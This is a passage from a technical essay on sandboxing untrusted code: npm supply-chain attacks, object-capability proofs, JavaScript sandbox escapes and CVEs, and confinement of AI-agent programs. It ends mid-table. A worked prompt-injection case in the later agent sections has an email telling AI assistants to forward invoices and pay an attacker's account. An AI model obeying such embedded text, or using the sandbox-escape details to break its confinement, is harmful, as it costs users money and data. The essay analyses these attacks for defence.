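Programmers download axios, a library for sending web requests, more than 100 million times a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious releases. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) reconstructs the attack in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*. The attacker had posed as a company's founder and invited the maintainer to a video meeting. There the maintainer installed a supposed software update, which gave the attacker control of the maintainer's machine.

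The only change from the previous version in axios 1.14.1 was a new dependency named plain-crypto-js, which axios's code never imported. When a developer installed axios, npm also installed plain-crypto-js and ran its install script. The script downloaded a remote-control program, deleted itself and replaced the package's `package.json` with a clean copy. The attack lasted about three hours before npm removed the releases.

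A LavaMoat policy would not have stopped any of these steps, because the malware ran before the application started and the application never loaded the package that contained it. The malware also had the developer's full authority, so it could have rewritten the policy file. The install-script list would have blocked the attack at the first step, unless the developer had approved the new script. *The Instagram Hack Was an AI Confinement Failure* (Shreves, 2026) quotes a post in which Endo's developers blamed the axios attack on packages having the full authority of whoever installs them. They were right about the cause, but compartments alone do not remove that authority during installation.

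An attacker could instead put malicious code in axios itself. LavaMoat's policies identify packages by path and not by version, so the new release would run under the old release's permissions. Suppose those include the network but no files and no way to start other programs:

| What the malicious release tries | Result under the old policy |
|---|---|
| Load the file-system module to read SSH keys | Fails |
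| Start a command shell | Fails |
| Import plain-crypto-js | Fails, because axios has no permission to import it |
| Replace `Array.prototype.push` | Fails, because the intrinsics are frozen |
| Copy passwords out of the application's requests and send them to the attacker | Succeeds |
| Change a server's reply before the application sees it | Succeeds |

The last two attacks use only what axios needs for its ordinary work. A policy entry can allow or deny a network function, but it can't limit which servers the function contacts or what it sends. To set those limits, the developer would have to put a firewall around the process or write a wrapper that accepts only certain addresses.

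The failed imports might crash the application, which would be a useful warning if the developer recognized it. But updates also routinely cause missing permissions in LavaMoat, and developers usually respond by regenerating the policy. LavaMoat would then scan the malicious release and add to the policy whatever file and shell access it found. If the developer accepts the new policy without reading it, the first three attacks in the table can succeed as well.

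The real malware might have had trouble even then. Its script scrambled the names of the modules it loaded, including the file-system module, to hide them from security scanners. LavaMoat's analysis probably wouldn't detect the names either, so the policy would omit those modules and loading them would fail. To get the permissions, an attacker would have to write the names openly, where a reviewer could see them.

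### Malware that runs with the program

A runtime policy would have been more useful against the hijacking of chalk and debug, two packages that color and print messages for programmers. On 8 September 2025 an attacker emailed their maintainer from a fake npm support address, stole the maintainer's account, and used it to publish malicious versions of 18 popular packages. The malicious code did little outside a browser. In a web page, according to Cycode's *npm debug chalk supply chain attack*, it took over the network and wallet functions and redirected cryptocurrency payments while the page still looked normal.

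The code can take over a function for the whole page only by changing the page's real global object. In a LavaMoat compartment, a package that assigned a new `fetch` would change only its own copy. The policy would therefore have blocked the main step of this attack if the website had used LavaMoat and had not given the package something like `document`, from which it could reach the real global object. *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, published after the attack by the security firm OtterSec, claims that with LavaMoat, malware in a dependency "cannot compromise the application". That is fair for a package that only colors text, but too strong for one with access to the page or the network.

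The attack also reached MetaMask's software kit for websites. GitLab's *MetaMask SDK indirectly exposed via malicious debug@4.4.2 dependency* (2025) warns developers who installed or updated the kit during a two-and-a-half-hour window that day. The kit runs in other companies' pages, so confining the packages inside the wallet does not protect those sites.

GitHub's announcement that npm would turn off install scripts gave attackers more reason to hide malware in code that runs with the program. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes an imitation of sorted-btree, a package for keeping data in order. Its author uploaded it nine days after the announcement. The package had no install scripts, and its malware started when a program stored an item. The malware then reported details of the machine to Slack and Telegram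 and fetched more code from a blockchain.

A sorting package doesn't need the network, so a narrow policy would have stopped both steps. But if a developer had just added indexed-btree, its policy would have had no earlier version to compare against. LavaMoat would have generated that first policy from the malicious code itself, and the developer would have had to notice that any network access it listed was suspicious.

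### Contracts as guests

A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement, such as a sale or an auction, on a blockchain. Many independently owned machines run it and must agree on the result. On most blockchains, the contract holds the participants' assets while it runs, so a mistake in its code can lose those assets.

Agoric's contracts are JavaScript modules that run as Hardened JavaScript guests. Each exports a function named `start`, which receives an interface to *Zoe*, Agoric's escrow service. This contract, slightly shortened from Agoric's *Zoe*, gives people back whatever they put in:

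```
1   const start = zcf => {
2       const refund = seat => {
3           seat.exit();
4           return 'The offer was accepted';
5       };
6       const makeInvitation = () =>
7           zcf.makeInvitation(refund, 'getRefund');
8       return harden({
9           creatorInvitation: makeInvitation(),
10          publicFacet: Far('publicFacet', { makeInvitation })
11      });
12  };
```

The argument `zcf` on line 1 is the interface to Zoe. Lines 2 to 5 handle an offer. The `seat` represents one person's place in the contract, and `exit()` ends the offer so that Zoe pays that person out. Lines 6 and 7 create an invitation, which is a capability to take part. Line 9 gives one to the contract's creator, and line 10 creates an object from which anyone with access to the contract can get another. `Far` marks an object that can receive messages from other vats. More complex contracts use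 this division between creator and public to keep administrative powers for their creators.

### What Zoe guarantees

Suppose Alice wants to trade three bricks for five wool, where bricks and wool are digital assets. She starts a swap contract and receives an invitation. She gives Zoe the invitation, her three bricks and a proposal that lists what she gives and wants. Zoe keeps the bricks and returns a promise for her payout. The contract also gives Alice an invitation for the other side of the trade, which she sends to Bob. Bob checks that the invitation came from the standard swap code and makes the matching offer with his five wool. The contract confirms that the offers match and asks Zoe to exchange the assets.

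The contract can only propose an exchange, and Zoe makes two checks before carrying it out. The first is *offer safety*, which Agoric's *Offer Safety* defines as a guarantee that users get at least what they wanted or a full refund of what they offered. For each participant, this must hold:

```
payout >= want   or   payout >= give
```

The comparison covers each kind of asset separately. The second check is that the exchange neither creates nor destroys assets. Applied to Alice and Bob, the two checks work like this:

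| Alice would get | Bob would get | Zoe's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wool | 3 bricks | Allowed, because both get what they wanted |
| 3 bricks | 5 wool | Allowed, because both get a refund |
| 4 wool | 3 bricks, with 1 wool for the contract's author | Refused, because Alice gets neither her wool nor her bricks |
| 3 bricks and 5 wool | Nothing | Refused, because Bob loses his wool |
| 6 wool | 3 bricks | Refused, because only 5 wool exist |

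These results depend on Zoe but not on the swap contract being correct or honest. Zoe holds everyone's assets, so it belongs to the trusted computing base of every contract.

Users also have to state what they want. If Alice leaves that part of her proposal empty, any payout satisfies it, and the contract may take her bricks. Zoe does not check that a contract follows its own rules. Suppose a bidder offers up to $100 for a painting in an auction where the winner should pay the second-highest bid, $60. A faulty contract could charge the full $100, or sell the painting to the wrong bidder and refund everyone else, without violating offer safety.

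A contract could also delay payouts. Agoric's *How Zoe ensures you won't leave empty handed* describes a second guarantee, *payout liveness*: once an offer ends, Zoe pays out promptly whatever the contract does. By default, users can end their offers at any time, and the request goes directly to Zoe, not through the contract's code. A contract may instead require a deadline. For example, someone who sells an option to buy an asset before Thursday must leave the asset in escrow until then. Users can also give up the right to withdraw, but then a contract that never finishes could hold their assets indefinitely.

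### The same result on every machine

Hardened JavaScript limits what a contract can reach, but a blockchain also needs *deterministic execution*, meaning every machine gets the same result from the same input. Otherwise the machines could record different owners for the wool. Compartments help by withholding the clock and random numbers, which would differ between machines. The order of messages can also change a result, so the blockchain has to fix one order for all the machines. Zoe's deadlines use a measure of time that the participants have agreed on, such as the number of blocks in the chain.

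The other missing part is *metering*, which counts the work a program does and stops it at a limit. A blockchain has to count steps of computation instead of seconds, because a time limit might stop a contract on a slow machine but let it finish on a fast one.

In Agoric's design, the system terminates a contract that loops forever or uses too many resources, and Zoe then pays out every open offer. When the company first described this protection, its test network did not yet include it. Even when the protection works, participants lose any deal in progress. Agoric's guides to Zoe, last updated in August 2022, don't include measurements of these mechanisms' overhead or cite a security audit.

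### Agoric in 2026

Agoric now concentrates on its own product, Ymax, a service for managing stablecoins (digital currencies usually tied to the dollar). Agoric's *2025/2026 Roadmap Update posted* announces a "product-led phase" that begins with Ymax. The service spreads a user's money among lending and savings services on several blockchains. According to Agoric's *$16M Is Deployed Through Ymax* (2026), customers had placed more than $16 million through it by 17 August 2026. The figure is Agoric's own, and one of the large customers was already an investor in the company. Ymax releases were still labeled beta in mid-2026.

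Zoe can refund only the assets it holds. Once Ymax has moved money to a lending service on another blockchain, the money's safety depends on that service and on the Ymax contract that manages the accounts. In *Ymax Portfolio Contract Beta Deployment*, Agoric asked its community to approve sending the company a "contract control object" that can deploy and upgrade the Ymax contracts. This object is a capability, and whoever holds it can replace the code that manages customers' money.

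## Confinement: what has been proved and what has failed

LavaMoat and Agoric both assume that code in a compartment cannot get out. This assumption combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The model confines. In a language that follows the object-capability rules, code cannot affect an object it has no path to.
- The language follows the model. After `lockdown()`, for example, JavaScript offers no other way to get a reference.
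- The program uses the language correctly. The host gives each guest only the references it meant to give.

Any of the three claims can fail while the others hold. Van Cutsem's log could be erased by its reader because of a mistake in the program, which Hardened JavaScript ran as designed. Researchers have proved the claim about the model under certain assumptions. For JavaScript as people run it, the evidence is mostly tests and the flaws people have found.

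### From capability safety to isolation

Miller argued informally that "only connectivity begets connectivity". In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly turned the argument into a theorem. They describe a running program by the contents of its memory, H, and the code still to run, t. The code's authority, auth(H, t), is an upper bound on the reads and writes it can make to memory that already exists.

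Guests that run one after another on the same page count as isolated if no guest writes to a location that a later guest reads, and no guest accesses a location the host has forbidden.

A language is *authority-safe* if running one guest can change another guest's authority only within limits. Suppose guest t runs to the end and changes the memory from H to K, while guest u waits its turn:

```
if t wrote nothing that u had authority to read:
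    auth(K, u) = auth(H, u)
otherwise:
    auth(K, u) ⊆ auth(H, u) ∪ auth(H, t) ∪ new
```

Here `new` means access to memory that t allocated while it ran. If the two guests are not connected, u's authority stays the same. If they are connected, t can add at most its own authority and `new` to u's.

Isolation follows from this. Suppose t starts with no authority to write anything u can read. Whatever t writes is then either outside u's authority or in new memory, so u's authority is unchanged when u runs. That authority doesn't include the memory t created, so u reads nothing t wrote. The same reasoning works for any number of guests, so the host only has to check the references that exist before the guests start.

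Maffeis and colleagues call a language capability-safe if a program's authority comes entirely from the capabilities it holds and whatever they lead to, and if running code can change that authority only within similar limits. They show that references in such a language spread only by the model's four rules, and prove that every capability-safe language is authority-safe. They also prove authority safety for a JavaScript subset that relies on a list of forbidden names and on checks added to the code, so isolation doesn't require object capabilities.

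The theorem assumes that a program always runs the same way, that each guest finishes before the next begins, and that the formal rules describe the whole language. Web pages only roughly meet these assumptions, because a guest's code can run again whenever the user clicks something. The isolation result also covers only guests that the host keeps apart, not those that share an object on purpose, such as the counter's writer and reader.

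Maffeis and colleagues proved that a JavaScript subset based on Cajita is capability-safe. Their proof uses the 1999 version of JavaScript and leaves out the translation from Caja's fuller language. Caja's later breaches involved HTML and newly added syntax, which the proof did not cover.

They also found flaws in ADsafe and FBJS while looking for a precise definition of authority. One ADsafe function checked that a guest's request wasn't for a script element, then read the request again before creating the element. A guest could supply an object that returned a harmless value the first time and a different one the second. In FBJS, any application could attach properties to a built-in function that all applications shared. Two applications could use this to exchange messages, and a single application could use it to replace functions that Facebook's own code relied on. `lockdown()` and `harden()`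 prevent this kind of tampering with shared functions.

### Proving that a wrapper is safe

Most useful programs share something with the untrusted code they run, usually through a wrapper such as a caretaker or a read-only view. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) worked out what a programmer has to prove about such a wrapper. Earlier researchers had verified particular programs, but had no way to state a wrapper's guarantees so that other proofs could use them.

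Their central notion is a *low value*, which is a value that is safe to share with untrusted code because nobody can extract a direct reference to private state from it. Take a function `readonly` that accepts a changeable memory cell and returns a function for reading it. They prove this:

```
if reading the cell always gives a low value,
then readonly(cell) is a low value
```

A cell that holds a number meets the condition, but Van Cutsem's log does not. A programmer trying to prove the log safe would have found the mistake.

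The main theorem, *robust safety*, concerns programs that give untrusted code only low values. If the programmer writes assertions into the trusted code, such as "this cell still contains 2", none of them ever fails, whatever the untrusted code does. Swasey and colleagues apply the theorem to sealers, caretakers and membranes, and checked every step in the proof assistant Coq. Their language allows several threads to run at once, a case in which E's mint would fail.

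Swasey and colleagues prove that untrusted code cannot corrupt private state, but they do not prove that it cannot learn secrets. A read-only wrapper, for example, is designed to reveal the contents of the cell it wraps. Their language is also much smaller than JavaScript and has no prototypes or proxies. The proofs are good evidence that a membrane can work, but anyone writing one in JavaScript still has to get every detail right.

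### Six sandboxes and 46,606 programs

Nobody has proved such results for all of JavaScript as browsers and Node.js run it, so people who build sandboxes have to test them. In *Sanddriller*, AlHamdan and Staicu (2023) built a tool that automatically searches for escapes by looking for *foreign references*, which are references inside the sandbox that lead to the host's built-ins.

Known escapes often look like ordinary code that uses an obscure feature. AlHamdan and Staicu therefore started with programs that people had written to test JavaScript engines: 41,034 from the language's official conformance tests and 5,572 from those of V8, the engine in Chrome and Node.js. SandDriller adds checks wherever a program might receive a reference from outside, such as the result of a function call, a caught error or an argument. Each check follows the reference to everything reachable from it and looks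 for three signs of trouble:

- It leads to a secret value that the tool has placed in the host's global scope.
- It gives access to the function that loads Node.js modules.
- It inherits from a different root prototype than the sandbox's own objects.

If a reference looks foreign, the program tries to use it to change something outside the sandbox, so every reported escape has actually happened. SandDriller also makes up to five variants of each program by adding an error-related pattern found in 9 of 27 known escapes.

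AlHamdan and Staicu tested six sandboxes. They ran five of them on three versions of Node.js (14.15, 15.12 and 16.12), and ADsafe in a browser. These totals add up their results for both sets of programs, including variants:

| Sandbox | Ran without error | Runtime error or timeout | Security errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ADsafe | 2,515 | 38,763 | 45,287 |
| near-membrane | 93,463 | 172,148 | 39,570 |
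| safe-eval | 97,564 | 175,679 | 35,536 |
| realms-shim | 130,835 | 189,156 | 115 |
| vm2 | 127,257 | 173,853 | 82 |
| `ses` | 129,007 | 191,849 | 0 |

The large numbers come from a few basic mistakes that many programs triggered. ADsafe, for example, depended on a separate checker whose newer versions no longer enforced ADsafe's rules. The maintainers of Salesforce's near-membrane replied that nobody used the version in question. The 82 errors in vm2 mattered more because it had about 3.5 million weekly downloads in October 2022.

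Only `ses` had no security errors. AlHamdan and Staicu suggest that frozen intrinsics may isolate guests better but also stop some legitimate code from running. Their figures only weakly support the second claim, since about 60% of runs under `ses` ended in an error or a timeout, compared with 59% under realms-shim, which doesn't freeze the intrinsics. A missing global object was the usual cause of the failures they examined. These failures also weaken the test, because a program that stops on its first line tests little of the sandbox.

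Realms-shim and `ses` both came from Agoric, but `ses` doesn't depend on Node.js's `vm` module to isolate guests. Realms-shim used `vm` to give each guest a separate set of intrinsics, and wrapped everything that passed between guest and host. AlHamdan and Staicu found that when a guest's code called itself endlessly, `vm` could produce an error object that belonged to the host, and no wrapper caught it. The same bug affected vm2. Node.js's developers declined to treat it as a vulnerability because their documentation already warned against using `vm` for untrusted code. The maintainers of realms-shim retired the package.

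### Two flaws in `ses` that the tests missed

A clean result from SandDriller doesn't prove that a sandbox is safe, as AlHamdan and Staicu point out. Endo's maintainers disclosed a critical flaw in `ses` on 8 August 2023, the day before the conference where AlHamdan and Staicu presented their work. OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10.

The flaw was in the search for import expressions in a guest's source text. The search skipped `import` after a dot, where it normally names a method. But JavaScript's spread syntax (`...`) also ends in a dot, so the search missed import expressions placed after it. A guest with no endowments could then make the host load a module. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9C4H-3F7H-322R* (2023), this gave guests on Node.js a clear way to run arbitrary code. A web page that restricted where its scripts could come from was mostly protected, and on XS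 a guest could usually load only files already on the device. The fix added a few characters to the search pattern.

SandDriller probably missed this for two reasons. A program would have needed that exact combination of syntax to expose it, and the engine tests may not have contained it. Even if they did, the damage happens when the host loads the module, and the guest's program discards the result of the import, so the tool has no foreign reference to find.

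The import expression has been a problem for many sandboxes. It caused Caja's breach in 2017. SandDriller used it to break out of vm2, and the same method then worked on another sandbox, SandTrap. Each team had designed its sandbox to control the ways of getting references that it knew about.

The flaw disclosed in April 2025 let guests see some of a web page's variables. OSV rates it 8.7, or high. GCVE's *GHSA-H9W6-F932-GQ62* (2025) explains that the proxy around guest code blocked every name it found on the host's global object. It let other names through so that a guest that misspelled a variable would get a helpful error. The maintainers had assumed that all top-level variables were properties of the global object, but those declared with `let`, `const` or `class` are not. If a page kept a login token in such a variable, any guest could have read it.

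The version that passed SandDriller's tests also had this flaw. But the flaw affected web pages and browser extensions, and AlHamdan and Staicu ran `ses` on Node.js, where programs are normally divided into modules and rarely have such variables. A student at Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea found the flaw. The repair slightly inconveniences programmers, because reading a misspelled name in a compartment now gives `undefined` instead of an error.

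Both flaws were in workarounds that `ses` needs on ordinary engines and that XS's built-in compartments make unnecessary.

### When a host object slips through

The confinement record of `ses` looks better than those of vm2, SandboxJS and Enclave. Those three also run guest code in the host's process, but they leave the host's built-ins mutable and use wrappers or checks to keep guest code from reaching them.

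The sandbox has to wrap every host object on every route to the guest, because an ordinary host object leads through its prototype to the host's built-ins, then to the host's `Function`, and so to the host's full authority. If the sandbox misses one object, the guest can take over the process, even if the object itself was harmless. Under `ses`, the guest would get only the powers of that object and of whatever it leads to, because the shared built-ins are frozen and `lockdown()` has disabled the route to `Function`.

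The critical flaws of 2026 include several versions of this mistake:

- Enclave, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22686* (2026), gave guests an unwrapped host error when a call to one of the host's tools failed.
- SandboxJS did not wrap the values that functions return, a flaw that OSV's *GHSA-58jh-xv4v-pcx4* (2026) rates 10 out of 10.
- vm2, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), let guests obtain the host's `process` object on Node.js 25. CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* traces this to that version's support for handling errors in WebAssembly.

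A second Enclave escape, reported in February, used the host error that `vm` produces during infinite recursion. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25533* (2026) cites the SandDriller paper, which had described the problem two and a half years earlier. Averlon's *CVE-2026-27597*, on a third escape, describes Enclave as a sandbox for code written by AI agents.

Other flaws were in the lists of what a guest may use. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25586* (2026) describes a second SandboxJS flaw, which let a guest turn off the list of permitted properties and then alter the host's prototypes. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* has at least 42 entries for 2026, many of which concern lists of Node.js modules. For example, a host could forbid the file-system module but still leave its newer, promise-based version available. In another, vm2 treated a package as approved because its name began with the name of an approved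 one.

Some of vm2's flaws would affect any system that gives guests real Node.js modules. vm2 wraps such a module so that the guest can't change it, but this doesn't tame the module, because its functions still run with the host's authority. Node.js's cryptography module includes a function that loads compiled code from a file, so a guest allowed to use it could run any code. A LavaMoat policy that allows the whole module would presumably give a package the same function.

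Repairs to vm2 have often been incomplete, and several of the 2026 entries describe ways around an earlier fix. The maintainers discontinued the project in 2023. According to the notice in the vm2 npm package, it contained critical security issues and nobody should use it in production. Development has since resumed, but the current documentation tells users to expect new escapes and recommends stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources.

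By contrast, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* had no entry for 2026 as of July. The difference in design is stronger evidence than the number of reports, because vm2 had about 200 times as many weekly downloads as `ses` in October 2022, which gave researchers and attackers far more reason to examine it.

### What references cannot limit

Even a perfect implementation of the object-capability model would leave some attacks open, such as endless loops. Under the theorem of Maffeis and colleagues, a guest that loops forever doesn't violate isolation, because the guests after it never run and so never read anything it wrote. The maintainers of `ses` told AlHamdan and Staicu that whoever uses the package is responsible for stopping endless loops and memory exhaustion.

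vm2 tries to stop both from inside the process, with limited success. Its time limit covers only the host's original call, and a guest can arrange for code to run after that call has returned. Its memory limit applies to single large requests, so a guest can still use up the memory with many small ones.

Restricting a guest's references also can't stop it from learning data through timing. Modern processors predict which instructions come next and start executing them early. A wrong prediction leaves traces in the processor's cache, and a program that measures memory access times can sometimes use them to work out data it has no reference to. None of the sandboxes AlHamdan and Staicu studied prevents this, though compartments make it harder by withholding access to the clock.

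Finally, the engine may contain bugs. JavaScript is memory-safe only if the software that runs it is correct, and much of that software is in C++, which isn't memory-safe. *Node.js Brotli Decoder Bug Could Allow Remote Code Execution* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a flaw in the code that unpacks Brotli, a compression format. The flaw affected every supported version of Node.js and could let an attacker run code by supplying data for a program to unpack. On an affected version, a guest whose only endowment is a function for unpacking Brotli data might be able to take over the whole process, and a review of its references wouldn't reveal the problem.

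For these reasons, the `ses` maintainers recommend running guests in a separate thread or process. The host can stop a thread that loops forever. A process gives more protection, because the operating system's limits on it still apply if a guest exploits a bug in the engine. Keeping secrets out of the guest's process also leaves much less for the guest to discover through timing attacks.

A boundary outside the language can fail too. Wasmtime runs WebAssembly programs in a sandbox enforced by its compiler. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported two compiler bugs in October that could let a program escape the sandbox. AlHamdan and Staicu also found problems in packages that use stronger barriers than `ses`. The package isolated-vm gives each guest its own memory inside the engine, but any reference the host shared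 with a guest let the guest run code in the host. Another package, jailed, put guests in a separate process but left Node.js's powerful built-ins available to them.

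## Agent plans as programs in restricted interpreters

A developer can review a library or a smart contract before running it, but an AI agent may write a new program for each request, and usually nobody reads it first. The harm such a program can do depends on the interpreter that runs it and the functions the host supplies.

### From tool calls to programs

Most agents act through *tool calls*. The model names a function and its arguments, the host runs the function, and the model reads the result before choosing the next call. Pydantic, which makes Python tools, tested this by giving a model three weather functions and asking it to compare London and Paris. The model ran four times, first to request both cities' coordinates, then their temperatures, then descriptions of their weather, and finally to write the answer. When Pydantic let the model write Python instead, it produced one program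 that made all six calls, and the model then ran a second time to write the answer. The task took 9.1 seconds instead of 12.2.

Programs also save space in the model's context, the text it can process at once. The internet company Cloudflare offers programmers more than 2,500 operations for controlling its services. According to InfoQ (2026), describing them all to a model would take over 1.17 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Cloudflare's server for agents needs about 1,000 tokens because it has only two tools, one for searching the operations and one for running a program. Varda and Pai suggest in *Code Mode* that models may also be better at writing programs than at calling tools directly, since they have seen a great deal of real TypeScript (JavaScript with type declarations) but only contrived examples of tool calls.

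The change also helps the host enforce limits. With tool calls, the host receives one request at a time, without the requests that will follow. A program sets out many steps at once, so the host can check them together before any are carried out. The interpreter carries out every operation as the program runs, so it can leave out dangerous operations or refuse a particular call. The host loses these advantages if it passes the program to Python's built-in `exec`, which runs it with the application's full authority.

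### Monty: an interpreter that starts with nothing

Monty is an interpreter for a subset of Python, which Pydantic wrote from scratch in Rust. Unless the host supplies functions or folders, a program in Monty can't open a file, use the network or start another program. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the interpreter doesn't block these operations; it simply doesn't contain them. The host adds endowments by name:

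```
code = "[m['subject'] for m in todays_mail()]"
session.feed_run(code, external_lookup={"todays_mail": todays_mail})
```

When the guest calls `todays_mail`, Monty pauses the program and passes the function's name and arguments to the host. The host runs the real function, and Monty resumes the program with the result. The host can also save the paused program and continue it later on another machine, for example after a person has approved the call (Pydantic, *monty 0.0.21*).

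Hosts can also share objects, for example by letting a guest read a bank account's balance and call `withdraw` but not `close`. If `withdraw` returned another object, Monty would not pass it to the guest unless the host had written a rule for wrapping it. This prevents the leak in Redell's caretaker, where a borrowed document could return unprotected paragraphs.

Monty restricts access to time and randomness less than a Hardened JavaScript compartment does. Guest programs can read the clock and draw random numbers by default, though the host can freeze the clock and fix the random sequence.

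The host's functions run outside the interpreter with the host's full authority. If one of them fetches any web address it receives, the guest can reach the whole network. Pydantic tells developers to check the arguments as they would any untrusted input.

The interpreter itself has been broken once in public. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that a contestant used a memory error to win the company's first bounty contest in under 48 hours. Nobody escaped in the second round. Pydantic has since moved Monty into a separate process, which contains crashes and keeps the host's secrets out of the guest's memory. But Pydantic puts no operating-system restrictions on that process, so a guest that took it over could still do damage.

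### Code Mode: an isolate with chosen services

Cloudflare's Code Mode runs JavaScript in an *isolate*, a separate instance of the V8 engine. The host gives it *bindings*, which are endowments that the code finds in an object called `env`. In this shortened example, the agent's program can read mail through `env.MAIL`:

```
env.LOADER.load({
    mainModule: "agent.js",
    modules: { "agent.js": agentCode },
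    env: { MAIL: mailReader },
    globalOutbound: null
});
```

`mailReader` refers to an object outside the isolate, and calls to it travel as messages, much as they do between E's vats. The last setting blocks network access. A host can instead supply a function that inspects each web request and adds any password before the request goes out, so the agent's code never receives the password.

In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta prefer bindings to filtered web requests, because a filter has to understand every detail of a request to judge whether it is safe. A wrapper that only reads mail, which is the simplest form of attenuation, offers no way to send it.

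Varda and colleagues also call JavaScript "the correct language for the job" because it was designed for sandboxing on the web. This is only partly true, since scripts on the same page can tamper with each other's built-ins. An isolate prevents this by giving each guest its own set. Isolates rely heavily on V8, however, and Varda and colleagues accept that security bugs are more common in V8 than in the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare therefore adds a second sandbox around the isolates and installs V8 security fixes within hours. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds, so the host can use a new one for every program.

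Cloudflare can also hold individual calls until a person approves them. Daniliants's *Introducing Agent Lee* describes an assistant in Cloudflare's control panel that runs such programs and asks the user before changing anything.

### One injected email, two kinds of agent

In both Monty and Code Mode, the model can read a program's output and then write another program, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay Acme's invoice if it has arrived, and otherwise to ask Acme to send it. The agent can search mail, send mail and make payments. An attacker sends a message headed "Acme invoice", requesting payment of $900 into account 5550 and telling AI assistants that they must first forward all invoices to an outside address.

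An agent that uses tool calls handles the request like this:

1. The model reads the request and searches the mail for "Acme invoice".
2. The host returns the attacker's message, so the model now has the user's request and the attacker's instruction in front of it.
3. The model chooses its next action. If it follows the instruction, it forwards the invoices.
4. The model returns to the original task and pays account 5550.

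Letting the model write programs doesn't necessarily help. If its first program prints the message, the model reads it before writing the second. The second program can then forward the invoices, because the task requires the host to supply a function for sending mail.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an alternative for agents that use websites, which they call *compile-and-execute*. The model writes the whole program before it sees any outside text. For the invoice, it might write this:

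```
1  message = newest_mail("Acme invoice")
2  invoice = extract(message, InvoiceForm)
3  if invoice.valid:
4      pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
5  else:
6      send_mail("billing@acme.example", "Please send your invoice.")
```

Line 2 calls a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only fill in a form, here with a yes-or-no answer, an account number and an amount. The quarantined model reads the attacker's instruction but can't send mail, and no line of the program forwards anything. The interpreter also disables `eval` and `exec`, so text from the message can't become code. Monty provides both functions, but it confines the code they run just as it confines the rest of the program.

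Piet and colleagues call the attack that this prevents *control-flow hijacking*, in which the attacker makes the agent take actions outside the user's task. They compare it to running an attacker's text with `eval`. In *outcome manipulation*, the attacker changes the result of the task through actions the program already contains, as if by altering one of its variables. That is still possible:

| What the attacker does | Agent using tool calls | Program fixed in advance |
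|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to forward all invoices | May forward them | Fails, because no line forwards mail |
| Tells the model that a fake invoice is valid | May pay it | May pay it on line 4 |
| Sends a newer message saying the invoice will be late | May leave the real invoice unpaid | May take the wrong branch and send a reminder |
| Sends a convincing fake invoice with no instructions | May pay it | May pay it on line 4 |

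Piet and colleagues leave the last attack out of their threat model because it would deceive a person too. They also assume that website owners and model providers are honest, and that the attacker is someone like a seller or reviewer. These limits are fair for comparing designs, but they don't prevent the user's $900 loss.

The loss depends on what the functions allow. If the host replaced `pay` with a function that pays only the account on file for Acme, the false account number would be useless, although the attacker could still influence the amount. The risk also depends on the task. Of the 860 test tasks for web agents in WebArena, Piet and colleagues judged that 161 would need a quarantined model. In the other 699, no model is exposed to injected instructions once the program is running, assuming the website offers a complete set of functions.

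### Fixing what each line does

A fixed program is safe only if each line always has the same effect. Most web agents work by clicking, and a click at the same place on the screen might open a product page or submit an order, depending on the page. Piet and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that use a quarantined model to locate buttons. Misleading text on a page can make that model choose the wrong button, even though the program hasn't changed. Piet and colleagues therefore want each website to offer named functions, such as one that adds a given product to the cart.

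Few websites have enough of these functions, so developers may ask a model to write them after exploring the site. Text that strangers posted on the site might cause the model to put a hidden request inside a function for reading reviews. Every later program that used the function would run the attacker's code. These functions are therefore part of the trusted computing base, and a person has to write or check them.

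The planner also has to read descriptions of its tools. Girrens and Wang (2026) warn in *SPA* that a malicious tool can influence the plan through its description before any message arrives. In their optional remedy, the planner invents the tools it needs from the user's request, and a later stage matches these to real ones. In their tests, about three-quarters of runs in this mode failed at the matching stage.

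If a program fails and the agent goes back to choosing actions one by one, the attacker's text can steer it again. Piet and colleagues suggest stopping instead, or rewriting the program using only an error code and the user's clarification. A third option is to continue step by step with the user's consent and fewer powers, such as read-only access.

If the user asks the agent to read the mail and follow whatever instructions it contains, no program can be complete in advance, because those instructions come from outside text.

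### CaMeL: labels that are not capabilities

To keep the attacker's account number out of `pay`, the interpreter has to track where the number came from. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, does this. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a planning model turns the user's request into a program, written in a subset of Python, and never receives the values the program handles. A second model, which has no tools, interprets untrusted text. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and the people who may receive it, and checks these labels against a tool's policy before calling the tool. A policy that allows payments only to account numbers the user supplied would block line 4 of the invoice program, because that number came from a message.

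The CaMeL paper calls these labels "capabilities", but a label gives the program no power to do anything. Labeling an account number as trusted doesn't let the program make a payment. A reference to `pay` does, but it doesn't record where the account number came from.

References therefore limit which actions a program can take, and labels limit what data it can use in them. *Information-flow control* restricts where data may travel after a program has read it. It helps when an agent has to send mail, because labels can distinguish an address the user typed from one that appeared in a message. Rajani, Garg and Rezk took a similar view of confused deputies when they proposed tracking where values come from.

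If the host forgets to supply a function, the task fails without harming anyone, but a badly written tool policy may let private data leak. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on every policy being correct and complete. The interpreter must also preserve the labels whenever a program combines or copies values, which adds to the trusted computing base. To judge such a program, a reviewer has to check its references, read the policies and trace each argument to its source.

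### SPA: checking the labels before anything runs

CaMeL checks labels as the program reaches each tool call. SPA, Girrens and Wang's own design, checks the whole plan before it starts. Its planner runs once per request and writes the plan in a language with six kinds of step:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
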